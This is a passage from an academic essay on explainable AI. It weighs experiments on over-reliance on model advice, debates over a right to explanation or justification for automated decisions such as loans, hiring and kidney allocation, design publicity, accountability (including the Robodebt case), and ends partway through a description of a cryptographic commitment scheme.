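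Buijsman reports that the model in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86% accurate, and that people who saw only its verdicts went from 55.5% right to 53.9%. He concludes that they wasted good advice by sticking to their own answers. But the 86% is the model's accuracy on reviews in general. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose the reviews for the experiment so that the model was right about only half of them. Someone who always followed its advice would have scored 50%, which is worse than the participants did alone. So the experiment can't show that people waste the advice of a more accurate model.

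It does show how badly people distinguish good advice from bad. The figures for switching below count only the cases where a participant and the model disagreed:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |

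Without the highlights, people were almost as likely to give in to a wrong verdict as to a right one. An adviser like this is useful only if it is right more often than the person, because the person's choices about when to follow it add nothing.

As evidence of over-reliance, Buijsman cites Dell'Acqua's experiment, which also tested a theory about effort. In a simplified version of the theory, a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter. She can always find the right answer by checking carefully, but the effort subtracts 0.2. If her adviser is right 75% of the time, following the advice is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.8, so she checks and is always right. If the adviser is right 85% of the time, following the advice is worth 0.85, so she stops checking. The better advice therefore lowers her accuracy from 100% to 85%.

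To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications, the first 12 of them for practice. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or a model that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their model was. As he had predicted, those with the 85% model spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the 75% model.

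The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker model and 74.4% with the better one. The two models' results differed significantly only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the difference would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two groups differed in only a few words, such as "very well" instead of "well". He is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort.

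Recruiters who used the better model were about ten percentage points less accurate than the model alone, and could have reached 85% by accepting all its recommendations. Without help, these recruiters found the right answer only 72.3% of the time, although the theory assumes that a careful recruiter finds it. Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

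The main difficulty for Buijsman's reply is that a reliabilist could agree that people use good advice badly, and conclude that removing them from the decision would improve outcomes more than giving them explanations. Buijsman assumes that a person will make the final decision, since rules for high-risk AI commonly require human oversight. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no reason based on outcomes to reject it.

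But a company can follow Collins's advice only if it knows that the model is better than its staff. Dell'Acqua knew this because he had the applicants' mathematics scores. When a recruiter overrules a model about who would be a good colleague, nobody can tell whether she has made the decision better or worse.

A model that is better on average may also be worse on a particular task. In a Big Think account, the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes a problem that consultants at Boston Consulting Group got right 84% of the time without AI. Those who used AI got it right only 60 to 70% of the time. The company had chosen a problem that the AI couldn't solve, so the result doesn't show how AI affects consultants in general, but it shows that people who are used to good advice may not notice when the advice is bad.

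### Whether explanations help people use advice

Standard post hoc explanations have mostly done little to help people tell good advice from bad. In the hotel experiment, highlighted words made people more willing to accept correct verdicts but no better at resisting wrong ones. Robbins cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning found SHAP explanations confusing and did no better with them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples led people to follow correct advice more often than explanations listing features did, but also made them worse at rejecting wrong advice.

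Explanations in ordinary language have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they increased the share of cases in which people used advice correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), so the explanations apparently made people more willing to agree without making them better at judging the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

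Telling people how often a model is right may help them more than explaining its outputs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier hotel-review study and found that people were better at telling when the model would outperform them if they saw its accuracy than if they saw heatmaps of influential words. This supports London's side of the argument, but accuracy figures have a limited effect. Buijsman reports an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

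He doesn't think the poor results count against explanation itself. Understanding how something works includes being able to predict what it will do, and people who saw standard explanations were no better at predicting the model's outputs. So the explanations may have failed because they didn't produce any understanding. Researchers can test whether people are able to predict a model separately from whether they use it well, so his defence doesn't rely on dismissing every unsuccessful explanation as not a real one. But he still has little evidence that real understanding would help.

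The better evidence comes from studies of explanations designed to make an answer easy to check. Buijsman cites experiments by de Jong and colleagues (2025) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which such explanations reduced over-reliance and improved people's decisions. In another experiment, by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much after its answers got worse.

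Suppose a program tells a clerk that a family earns too much for a housing benefit. If it says only that income was the most important factor, she learns almost nothing. If it lists the five payslips it used, she can add them up herself and may notice that one belongs to a neighbour. Similarly, in the large experiment with language models, people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited its sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who trusted an AI system more tended to use its explanations, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. This is only a correlation. The evidence may have made people cautious, or people who were already cautious may have been more likely to look at it.

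Even a useful explanation helps only if someone reads it critically. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A loan officer who already wanted to refuse an applicant might therefore accept a bad reason for doing so.

The payslips help the clerk even if the program didn't base its answer on them. An explanation used to check an answer doesn't have to describe the model truthfully, which avoids most of the problems with LIME and SHAP. But such explanations give little support to the explicability principle, which concerns how the system works. They also help only when somebody can check the answer, and no list of documents would let a recruiter confirm that one candidate was better than another.

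### Opaque help with explainable decisions

Under Buijsman's proposal, people may use opaque AI to help them reach a decision but not to provide the decision itself, so that they can still explain it without mentioning the AI. By this standard, the Copenhagen system was used for the wrong task, because its alert answered the question dispatchers had to decide. A system that prompted them to ask whether the patient was breathing normally would fit the proposal better, but the trial doesn't show whether it would save more lives.

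One of Buijsman's examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctors' uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they know how to interpret, so they can explain it fully. They may be less able to explain why they didn't run some other test if the system never suggested it and they had stopped considering it themselves. Buijsman recognises this risk and assumes that doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests. He gives no results for patients.

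In Buijsman's second example, a Swedish breast cancer screening programme replaced one of its usual two radiologists with a model. The remaining radiologist and the model examined each scan separately, and a woman went for further tests if either found something suspicious. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and found more cancers. The radiologist couldn't over-rely on the model because she didn't see its assessment first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise reports that combining independent judgements by people and AI improves accuracy.

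But when only the model finds something suspicious, no person can explain why the woman has to come back. Buijsman answers, correctly, that the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the model, but he also calls the recall a high-stakes decision. The recall is presumably acceptable because the model has proved reliable and further tests will soon show whether it was right. Those are reliabilist reasons, and they apply because a hospital can check whether the woman has cancer.

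Hiring, where no such check exists, is a harder test. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants at a recruitment company to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants with AI interviewers received 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. So a company can use AI to interview applicants on a large scale while people make the decisions, and a recruiter can justify a rejection by what the applicant said. However, more offers don't prove that the recruiters chose better people, and the AI's questions still affected which answers they had to judge.

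Buijsman's last example is a health insurer whose model scores every claim. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically, and an employee examines the rest without AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it. Buijsman thinks this satisfies both sides, because the insurer can use an opaque model to handle many of the claims, and the people it pays automatically have no objection to the decision.

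The employee's explanation leaves out how the claim reached her desk. Suppose the model sends her 10% of the claims from one group of customers and 30% of those from another, and she rejects 20% of the claims she sees from each. The insurer then rejects 2% of the first group's claims and 6% of the second's, although she has treated everyone alike and can give a good reason for every rejection. If the two groups' claims are equally sound, the model has made rejection three times as likely for the second group as for the first. The insurer could discover the gap by comparing outcomes, as Krishnan recommends, but a customer who read only the explanation of her own rejection would not know about it.

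## Whether people are owed an explanation, a justification or a good outcome

Writers on explainable AI have paid less attention to the people affected by decisions than to the people who use the systems. An employee who rejects an insurance claim needs to know whether the claim is sound, while the customer may want to dispute the rejection or avoid another one next year. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, cites a survey of over 100 texts that lists twenty-eight aims of explainable AI, none of which is to help decision subjects influence the outcome. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, add that researchers have mostly asked what explanations are and how to program them, and much less often why anyone should have a right to one.

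Philosophers who ask this question disagree about what the insurer owes its customer. It might owe her a true account of what produced the rejection, or good reasons for the rejection, even if those reasons played no part in it. Or it might owe her no reasons at all, as long as its system treats customers well overall.

### Why John gave blood

Babic and colleagues argue that people are owed good reasons, using a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act. A normative reason is one that makes the act right, or at least acceptable. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. That explains what he did but doesn't make it right, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

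When a bank uses a model, the counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever produced the model's output. Babic and colleagues think nobody can discover what that was when the model is very complex, and they reject LIME and SHAP as guides to it. They conclude that people have a right to a justification, but not an explanation, for decisions about jobs, loans or social care. Humans would have to write the justifications, because Babic and colleagues don't trust machines to choose between competing values.

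They also argue that an explanation wouldn't be enough even if people could get one. Suppose a hospital's model predicts when a patient will die. Explaining how it made the prediction wouldn't settle whether her doctor should tell her. Or suppose an algorithm allocates organs by simple, fair rules, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients can understand this algorithm perfectly, and understanding it makes them trust it less.

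The sports car example also shows why explanations are useful. Patients know about the car only because they can read the algorithm. If the hospital had instead sent each patient a letter justifying their place by their health and chances of survival, the patients might never have learned about the car.

### The judge's mind and the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in the US federal courts. An appeal judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion for legal errors. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, she doesn't investigate his actual motives. This works because the quality of a legal argument doesn't depend on who makes it. For example, whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands doesn't depend on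 the judge's feelings about wetlands.

A trial judge chooses his own reasons and signs them, but an opaque model writes no opinion, so somebody else has to write one afterwards. An appeal would then review reasons that may have played no part in the decision. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. A bribed judge can write an excellent opinion and reach the right result. If the losing side still has a complaint, good reasons don't always make up for how a decision was produced. Appeal courts can mostly ignore motives because other rules deal with them, such as those that bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest.

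Their main AI example is a model that ranks patients for scarce kidneys. It puts a patient called Tom low in the queue, and he asks why. To justify his place, the hospital would compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and perhaps how long he would live afterwards. The hospital might also hold that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

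In an extreme version, the queue consists of 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The model gives the white patients the first 50 places and puts Tom, who is Black, 57th. That ranking seems hard to justify, although Babic and colleagues consider the defence that the hospital drew lots. A fair lottery would produce this split about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should believe the hospital without records of the draw. Babic and colleagues also think that a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys, though it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency. They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the results or both.

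Most cases are less obvious. Suppose a hospital has a policy of treating the sickest patients in a flu outbreak, and finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may have been sicker, in which case the policy is working as intended, or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss many sick Black patients. Babic and colleagues say that whether the policy is still justified may depend on which of these is true. The hospital therefore has to find out why its decisions came out as they did before it can justify the policy, and finding that out is already a kind of explanation. It can do this without looking at how a model works inside, for example by having doctors examine some of the patients it refused.

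A hospital could also pick whichever reason suits each case, telling one patient that he is too ill to benefit from a kidney and another that she is well enough to wait. Both statements might be true and relevant without describing how the model ranks people. Babic and colleagues reply that a decision-maker who switches rationales should say so and justify the switch. They also think that having to state any reason checks power, because others can then challenge that reason. That is true, but a patient who sees only her own letter can't tell that the hospital has switched.

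### A correct label reached through race

Robbins describes a case that is harder for their view to handle. An algorithm flags someone as a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he happens to be one. Robbins says that the label is correct but that the explanation fails to justify it. If we add that the man has threatened a witness, a judge could write a sound justification for treating him as high-risk that does not mention race.

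How badly this wrongs him depends on how his race affected the result. Suppose the program labels anyone who scores at least 10 points, and adds 6 points for a threat and 5 for being Black. The man scores 11. A white man who made the same threat scores 6 and doesn't get the label. The threat is a good reason for the label, but it isn't enough to get a white man labelled, and the judge's justification conceals this. If a threat were worth 10 points, the Black man would have received the label whatever his race and would have less to complain about, but the program would still add 5 points to the scores of Black men who had threatened nobody.

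Babic and colleagues could answer that the judge has justified too little, and that a proper justification would have to defend treating the two men differently. This seems right. But they also say that race should never enter into the decision. That rule concerns what produced the decision, so a court can't show that it followed the rule without knowing something about the program's actual grounds. The right to a justification therefore includes a right to part of an explanation.

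In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) thinks that post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can supply this part. They would probably detect the use of race by the program in the example, which has race as an input, but they might miss a program's use of stand-ins for race. Robbins (2025) agrees about what people need here but doesn't trust post hoc methods to provide it. He writes that if a program rated an employee's performance as very bad, her employer would want to know, before firing her, which considerations the program had actually used.

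### The odds for one person

Results alone can give a court good evidence against a program, but they can't identify the people whose cases race decided. Suppose a court compares 100 Black convicts with 100 white convicts who have the same records, and finds that the program labelled 30 of the Black convicts and 20 of the white convicts. If race only ever counts against Black convicts, about 10 of the 30 got the label because of it. On these figures, the chance that race decided the case is about one in three for each of the 30 men.

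The totals can hide the use of race. If the program added points for being Black in one city and subtracted them in another, the two groups might receive the label equally often, even though the program used race to score people in both cities. Comparing the groups within each city would reveal this.

A system's results can show that it is unjust without showing whether it was unjust to a particular man. To find that out, someone has to change his race in the program's input, keep everything else the same and run it again. If the label he was given disappears, race made the difference. This is a small explanation, but he can't produce it himself because he has no access to the program.

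### Before and after a decision

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge or the rules. He therefore can't avoid punishment by obeying the rules, and he can't prove his innocence. Vredenburgh says he lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can meet them. Afterwards, they need to be able to spot a mistake or unfair treatment and have it put right. She also includes having a say in what the rules are.

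Her argument for a right to explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Some institutions have great power over people's lives, and people can't realistically avoid them.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves in this informed way.
3. People can't do so without explanations.
4. The institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

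None of this is specific to AI, and Vredenburgh says a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm. Robbins similarly holds that the duty to explain applies to decisions rather than machines.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection to the third step, that people only need evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, though he was qualified for them all. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what a "red" score might mean. They would need someone to tell them why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

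She asks for less than the title of her article suggests. Institutions must state the rule they apply, the main reasons for it and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. They usually don't have to reveal what moved the decision-maker in a particular case. Her example is an Australian program that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the picker earned nothing and properly claimed benefits, and would send the picker a bill. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their bills were wrong without needing an explanation of their own case.

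Vredenburgh, like Babic and colleagues, asks institutions for normative reasons. The main difference is that her explanations have to be true of the rule the institution uses, so a hospital or a court can't satisfy her by finding a good reason afterwards. If the program that labels convicts adds points for race, a true explanation has to include that.

This makes the fourth step harder, because with an opaque model nobody may know the rule. Vredenburgh suggests that engineers build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and use it to explain decisions. She admits that this description may be somewhat inaccurate, and a simple imitation could easily leave out race. She therefore varies the requirement with the stakes. She would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply when an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things to which people are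 entitled. A rougher description may be enough when it distributes benefits.

She would also give people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. A caseworker who sees hundreds of these notices can also spot patterns that a single claimant couldn't. This may be the most practical part of her proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network.

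### A perfect recruiter

Vredenburgh's rule for benefits has a gap. She says that people in a fair competition don't need any particular level of understanding, as long as they are equally well placed. But job applicants are equally well placed if none of them has any idea what criteria the model uses, so her rule would allow this.

Vaassen thinks an opaque AI system would wrong people even if it made good decisions and they could contest them. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that screens every application for a government job and picks better candidates than any other system or team of people. It is unbiased, and the public trusts it. The government answers for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have a non-AI system review their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government therefore can't tell whether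 to improve her marks, go abroad on an exchange or stay in the student union. She also can't weigh this ambition against other things she wants, such as a family or time to learn the sitar.

Vaassen takes this to show that opacity can damage people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own plans, even if nothing else is wrong with a system. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outputs. If she doesn't know what causes them, she doesn't know how to change them, so the damage is hard to separate from the opacity. He adds that it's less fair to hold people responsible for failing to reach a goal if they couldn't have learned how to reach it.

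The argument also helps determine how much explanation is enough. The student needs to know the patterns that hold for most applicants, such as that candidates without a degree almost never succeed. She doesn't need the code, and it would be useless to tell her that a Twitter name without numbers raises the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02 percent. She also needs to know the patterns before she chooses her courses, because an explanation sent with the rejection letter would come several years too late.

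Giving her what she needs would still be difficult. The government might retrain GOV-1 every year, so its criteria may have changed by the time she graduates. A promise to keep the criteria stable could help her more than a perfect account of this year's model. If the government announced that exchanges count in an applicant's favour, students might also go on exchanges only for that reason, and an exchange would then be weaker evidence about them. Vredenburgh's answer to this kind of problem is to tell people what actually produces good results rather than which proxies the institution measures, but with an opaque model, the proxies may be all that anyone knows.

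Seth Lazar argues, in Buijsman's summary, that AI systems create new power over people and intensify existing power, and that in a democracy those who hold power must have proper authority and use it by legitimate procedures. Good results can't replace either. An official who took over a welfare office without authority would have no right to be there, even if she ran it very well. Lazar thinks explanations are necessary because the people who authorise the use of power must be able to check that officials are using it properly. This is a reason to explain the system to citizens, but it's less clear that it gives each claimant a right to an account of her own case. The argument also fits a welfare office better than a bank, because no electorate appointed the bank.

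### Judging the results instead

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts most of the reasons for wanting explanations. People could use explanations to check that decisions are fair, to pursue their goals and to see whether a system harms society. But she argues that the explanations that would serve these purposes are mostly unavailable.

On her account, explaining a decision means identifying a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have been different. The right factor depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because they have no long record of borrowing. Knowing this may be enough if the applicant wants to do better next time. If they want to know whether the refusal was fair, they also need to know why the record counts. It might be evidence that people handle credit responsibly, or it might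 only correlate with wealth, in which case the bank would be favouring the rich.

Taylor sees three problems for a right to such explanations. First, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably find the difference makers in complex models, and an explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help an applicant. Second, people often want reasons, and a model may have none. She compares asking a model for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. Third, banks, hospitals, schools and the police would have to open their decisions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, and only a very strong case could justify a right that imposes this burden.

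The first two problems look less serious for the mortgage than she suggests. The bank can rerun the model to find out whether the borrowing record made the difference, as with the convict's race. The model may have no reason for counting the record, but the bank's staff chose what it should predict and which facts it receives. They can also test whether borrowing records still predict repayment among people with similar wealth. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation might be a good way to end that secrecy. The burden is a better objection, and it explains why Vredenburgh asks for general rules rather than a detailed history of each decision.

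Taylor proposes to judge automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes sentencing more racist, that is enough to condemn it, even if nobody knows how it works. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is about what women face rather than what men think or feel. An advantage of judging by results is that an institution can't excuse a pattern of bad results by pointing to its good intentions.

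She admits that it is unclear how well results can protect individual autonomy. GOV-1 suggests that they can't do it alone, since its results are as good as anyone could ask for and the student still doesn't know what to study. A further difficulty arises in one of Taylor's examples, the calculated grades that replaced final exams for many British school students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calculation took account of how well a school's students were expected to do, which lowered grades at underperforming schools. An excellent student at one of these schools couldn't show that her grade was wrong, because she never sat the exam and nobody knows how she would have done. She could object that other people's performance had helped to determine her grade, but only because the rule was known.

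In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg take a middle position. According to MINT Research's summary, they argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, but accept that explanations sometimes matter. This may be easier to defend than Taylor's view. The fruit picker needs to know the rule, and the labelled man needs to know whether race made the difference, but someone whose music service recommends a dull song needs no explanation.

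### Opaque minds

Another objection is that these demands set a double standard. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that human judges and committees can be as opaque as an algorithm. A committee that turns down a job applicant might say that her references were unconvincing or that she lacks experience, but nobody asks what happened in the members' brains. On this view, it is fair to expect only explanations at a similar level from AI.

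Vaassen doubts that we can simply apply the human standard to AI. An explanation such as "the references were unconvincing" describes what the committee believed and wanted, and many philosophers deny that current AI systems have beliefs or goals. The human standard also fails with people. A committee may consistently mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names without any member intending to. Each member can sincerely say that the references were unconvincing, and none would report the pattern that matters to the applicants.

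This weakens the complaint about a double standard. If people's stated reasons are often wrong, one could conclude that AI needn't do better, or equally that committees should do more, for example by removing names from applications. Babic and colleagues argue from the opacity of human minds that nobody should look for true motives, but the applicant with the foreign-sounding name has reason to disagree, because the name may have affected the decision.

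Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the difference in standards, arguing that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. One reason for this is that engineers can rerun a model with one fact changed, such as a name, which nobody can do with a committee. If a bank can easily find out whether the name affected the decision, it has less excuse for not knowing than a committee has.

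Vaassen's own argument avoids the issue because it doesn't need to show that AI is special. A committee that refuses to tell students what it looks for damages their plans just as GOV-1 does. Vredenburgh's argument doesn't need to show this either, since the right it defends applies to every powerful institution that people can't avoid. Vaassen also turns the charge against critics of post hoc methods. They complain that these methods leave out details of what the model did, but every explanation leaves out details. He thinks researchers have to test case by case whether a method reliably gets the important causes right in the setting where people use it, and that this is the fair way to judge it.

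### Publishing the design

If nobody can explain individual decisions well enough, an institution can still be open about what it built and why. In 2021, Michele Loi and colleagues called this "design publicity". Buijsman, who has made a similar proposal, says that under design publicity the institution publishes the goals of its system, how engineers turned those goals into something a computer can measure, and how well the system achieves them. That includes its biases and whether human oversight and complaints procedures work, but not the inner workings of the model.

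A bank, for instance, might announce that it wants to lend to people who will repay, and that its model predicts whether a borrower will miss three payments in two years. It might also publish the model's error rates and how many complaints succeed. Readers could then object that the measure treats someone who missed payments while in hospital like someone who never meant to pay, or ask why so few complaints succeed. They would not need to know how the model combines its inputs to raise either point, and both concern choices that people at the bank made. Some philosophers would go further and have institutions publish their moral reasons for these choices, so that citizens can see who is responsible for how a system distributes benefits and burdens.

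This provides much of what Lazar and Vredenburgh want, because people can judge the system, argue about its rules and to some extent plan around it. It does less for someone with a complaint about her own case. Buijsman points out that a mistake in one decision needn't make the whole system unacceptable, so she may have a valid complaint even if the bank's published figures are excellent.

Suppose the bank measures its mistakes by lending to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have refused, and publishes the finding that 60 of them repaid. A woman whom the model refused now knows that about 30% of people in her position would have repaid, but she can't tell from the figures whether she is one of them. If the bank also shows her the data it held on her, she can correct any errors. If the data are right, she still can't argue against how the model got from her circumstances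 to a refusal, because nobody has told her how it did. She could ask for a loan officer to decide again and give his reasons, and she could argue with those. But if he also refuses her, she still won't know whether the model had refused her for a reason he would have rejected.

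## Whether demands for explanation draw attention away from accountability

Some critics of the explicability principle think that demanding explanations encourages people to settle for an explanation without accountability. Suppose a bank tells an applicant why its model refused her, and the reason is a bad one. Someone at the bank might then have to defend the refusal to a body that could overturn it. Or she might just have a letter proving that the bank treated her badly.

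### What holding someone to account involves

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is about European Union institutions, but writers on AI often borrow its definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, parliament, auditor or journalist.

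The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can usually only expose bad conduct and recommend changes, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister. The consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation. But Bovens insists that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into three steps: the actor gives an account, the forum debates and judges it, and consequences may follow.

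A bank's letter that names an applicant's debts and recent job change as the main reasons for a refusal provides little accountability in Bovens's sense. The applicant can't make the bank answer questions, though she could take the letter to a court or regulator that can. The letter also describes what the model did with her data, whereas Bovens requires the actor to explain its own conduct. An explanation of the model's output is at most part of that account, because the bank would also have to say why it bought the model, how it tested it, and how it responded to complaints.

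This difference is easy to overlook. *Follow the Norm* uses Bovens's definition of accountability but treats a language model as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons serve as the account. It presents this as a method for auditing and doesn't claim that the model is a moral agent. A model owes nobody an account and has nothing to lose, so the forum still needs a person or company to question.

Critics say that explanations of AI decisions are not enough for accountability, that accountability is possible without them, and that demanding them displaces it. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. Even if explanations are neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability, it doesn't follow that people who demand them stop trying to hold anyone accountable.

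### The work left to individuals

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to explanation is probably not the remedy that people harmed by algorithms need. They compared it to privacy notices, which give people information and a formal choice that most lack the time and expertise to use. In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency, including that disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, and that it leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information.

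Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and the bank sends each of them an accurate explanation. If 50 complain and 40 of them win, the bank has corrected 4% of its mistakes, and the people who complained probably had the most time and confidence. A regulator that found the fault could make the bank review all 1,000 cases. Neither article measures how often people use the explanations they get, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, which are invented.

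Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reach a similar view from a more favourable starting point. They treat explanation as one of several tools for accountability. In their account, society usually demands an explanation when a decision has affected someone other than the decision-maker, there is some reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. It is usually useful because somebody could get compensation or prevent the error from happening again. If there is no remedy, they don't think the cost of producing the explanation is justified.

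They also describe an arrangement that leaves individuals with less of the work. In most US discrimination cases, the person complaining must first produce evidence of intentional bias. But in cases about jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain itself. The explanation then comes after a forum has become involved.

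Buijsman thinks individuals still need explanations to contest decisions. They can find wrong or missing data by checking their records, but he sees no good substitute for an explanation when they want to dispute the reasoning.

Buijsman considers an alternative proposed by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, a system in which people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the existing one. He objects that nobody knows exactly what rule an opaque model follows, so it would be hard to say how the new rule differs or why it is better. A bank, for example, would struggle to compare how many mistakes each rule makes, because it doesn't know which of its refusals were mistakes. So people may need an explanation to make some challenges, even though it never guarantees that anyone will listen to them.

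### A rule that fitted in one sentence

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an intelligible rule can achieve little. The scheme billed the fruit picker in Vredenburgh's example by averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights. It used no learned model, and anyone with a calculator could check the result.

According to the 2023 royal commission report on Robodebt, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way, because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The government introduced the scheme in 2015 without changing the law. Previously, when income records did not match, staff would investigate, often by asking employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, people who disputed a bill had to prove it wrong themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

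At first, the letters did not make clear how the department had calculated the debts. By early 2017, campaigners and journalists had explained the method publicly, but the averaging continued until November 2019.

During those years, people could appeal, and some won. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, so no higher body reviewed the ruling, and the government went on billing other people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated, but the Ombudsman's 2017 report did not call the scheme unlawful. The royal commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. The averaging ended only when the government was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars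 from about 433,000 people and had collected about 750 million.

Robodebt supports the claim that explanation is not enough. For almost three years, the public knew the rule and could see why it was wrong. Each tribunal ruling affected only one person's debt, and the people running the scheme faced no consequences serious enough to stop it.

The explanation was still useful in this case because it let lawyers and claimants attack the averaging, which would have been harder if an opaque model had produced the same bills. The case provides little evidence about whether explanation draws attention away from accountability. Officials concealed a legal problem, but they didn't offer an explanation of the program as a substitute for answering for it.

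### Accountability without the model's reasons

Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct. The claim that accountability can do without explanations therefore makes sense only if it refers to explanations of a model's outputs. A hospital may be able to account for how it bought, tested and supervised a model without knowing why the model flagged a particular scan as suspicious.

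In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe a way for an organisation to prove that it followed a rule without publishing the rule. It works roughly like this:

1. Before making any decisions, the organisation puts its rule in a sort of sealed digital envelope and publishes the envelope. Nobody can read the rule, and the organisation can't change it without being caught.
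2. It applies the rule to each person's data.
3. With each decision, it publishes a mathematical proof that the result follows from the sealed rule and that person's data. The proof reveals neither.
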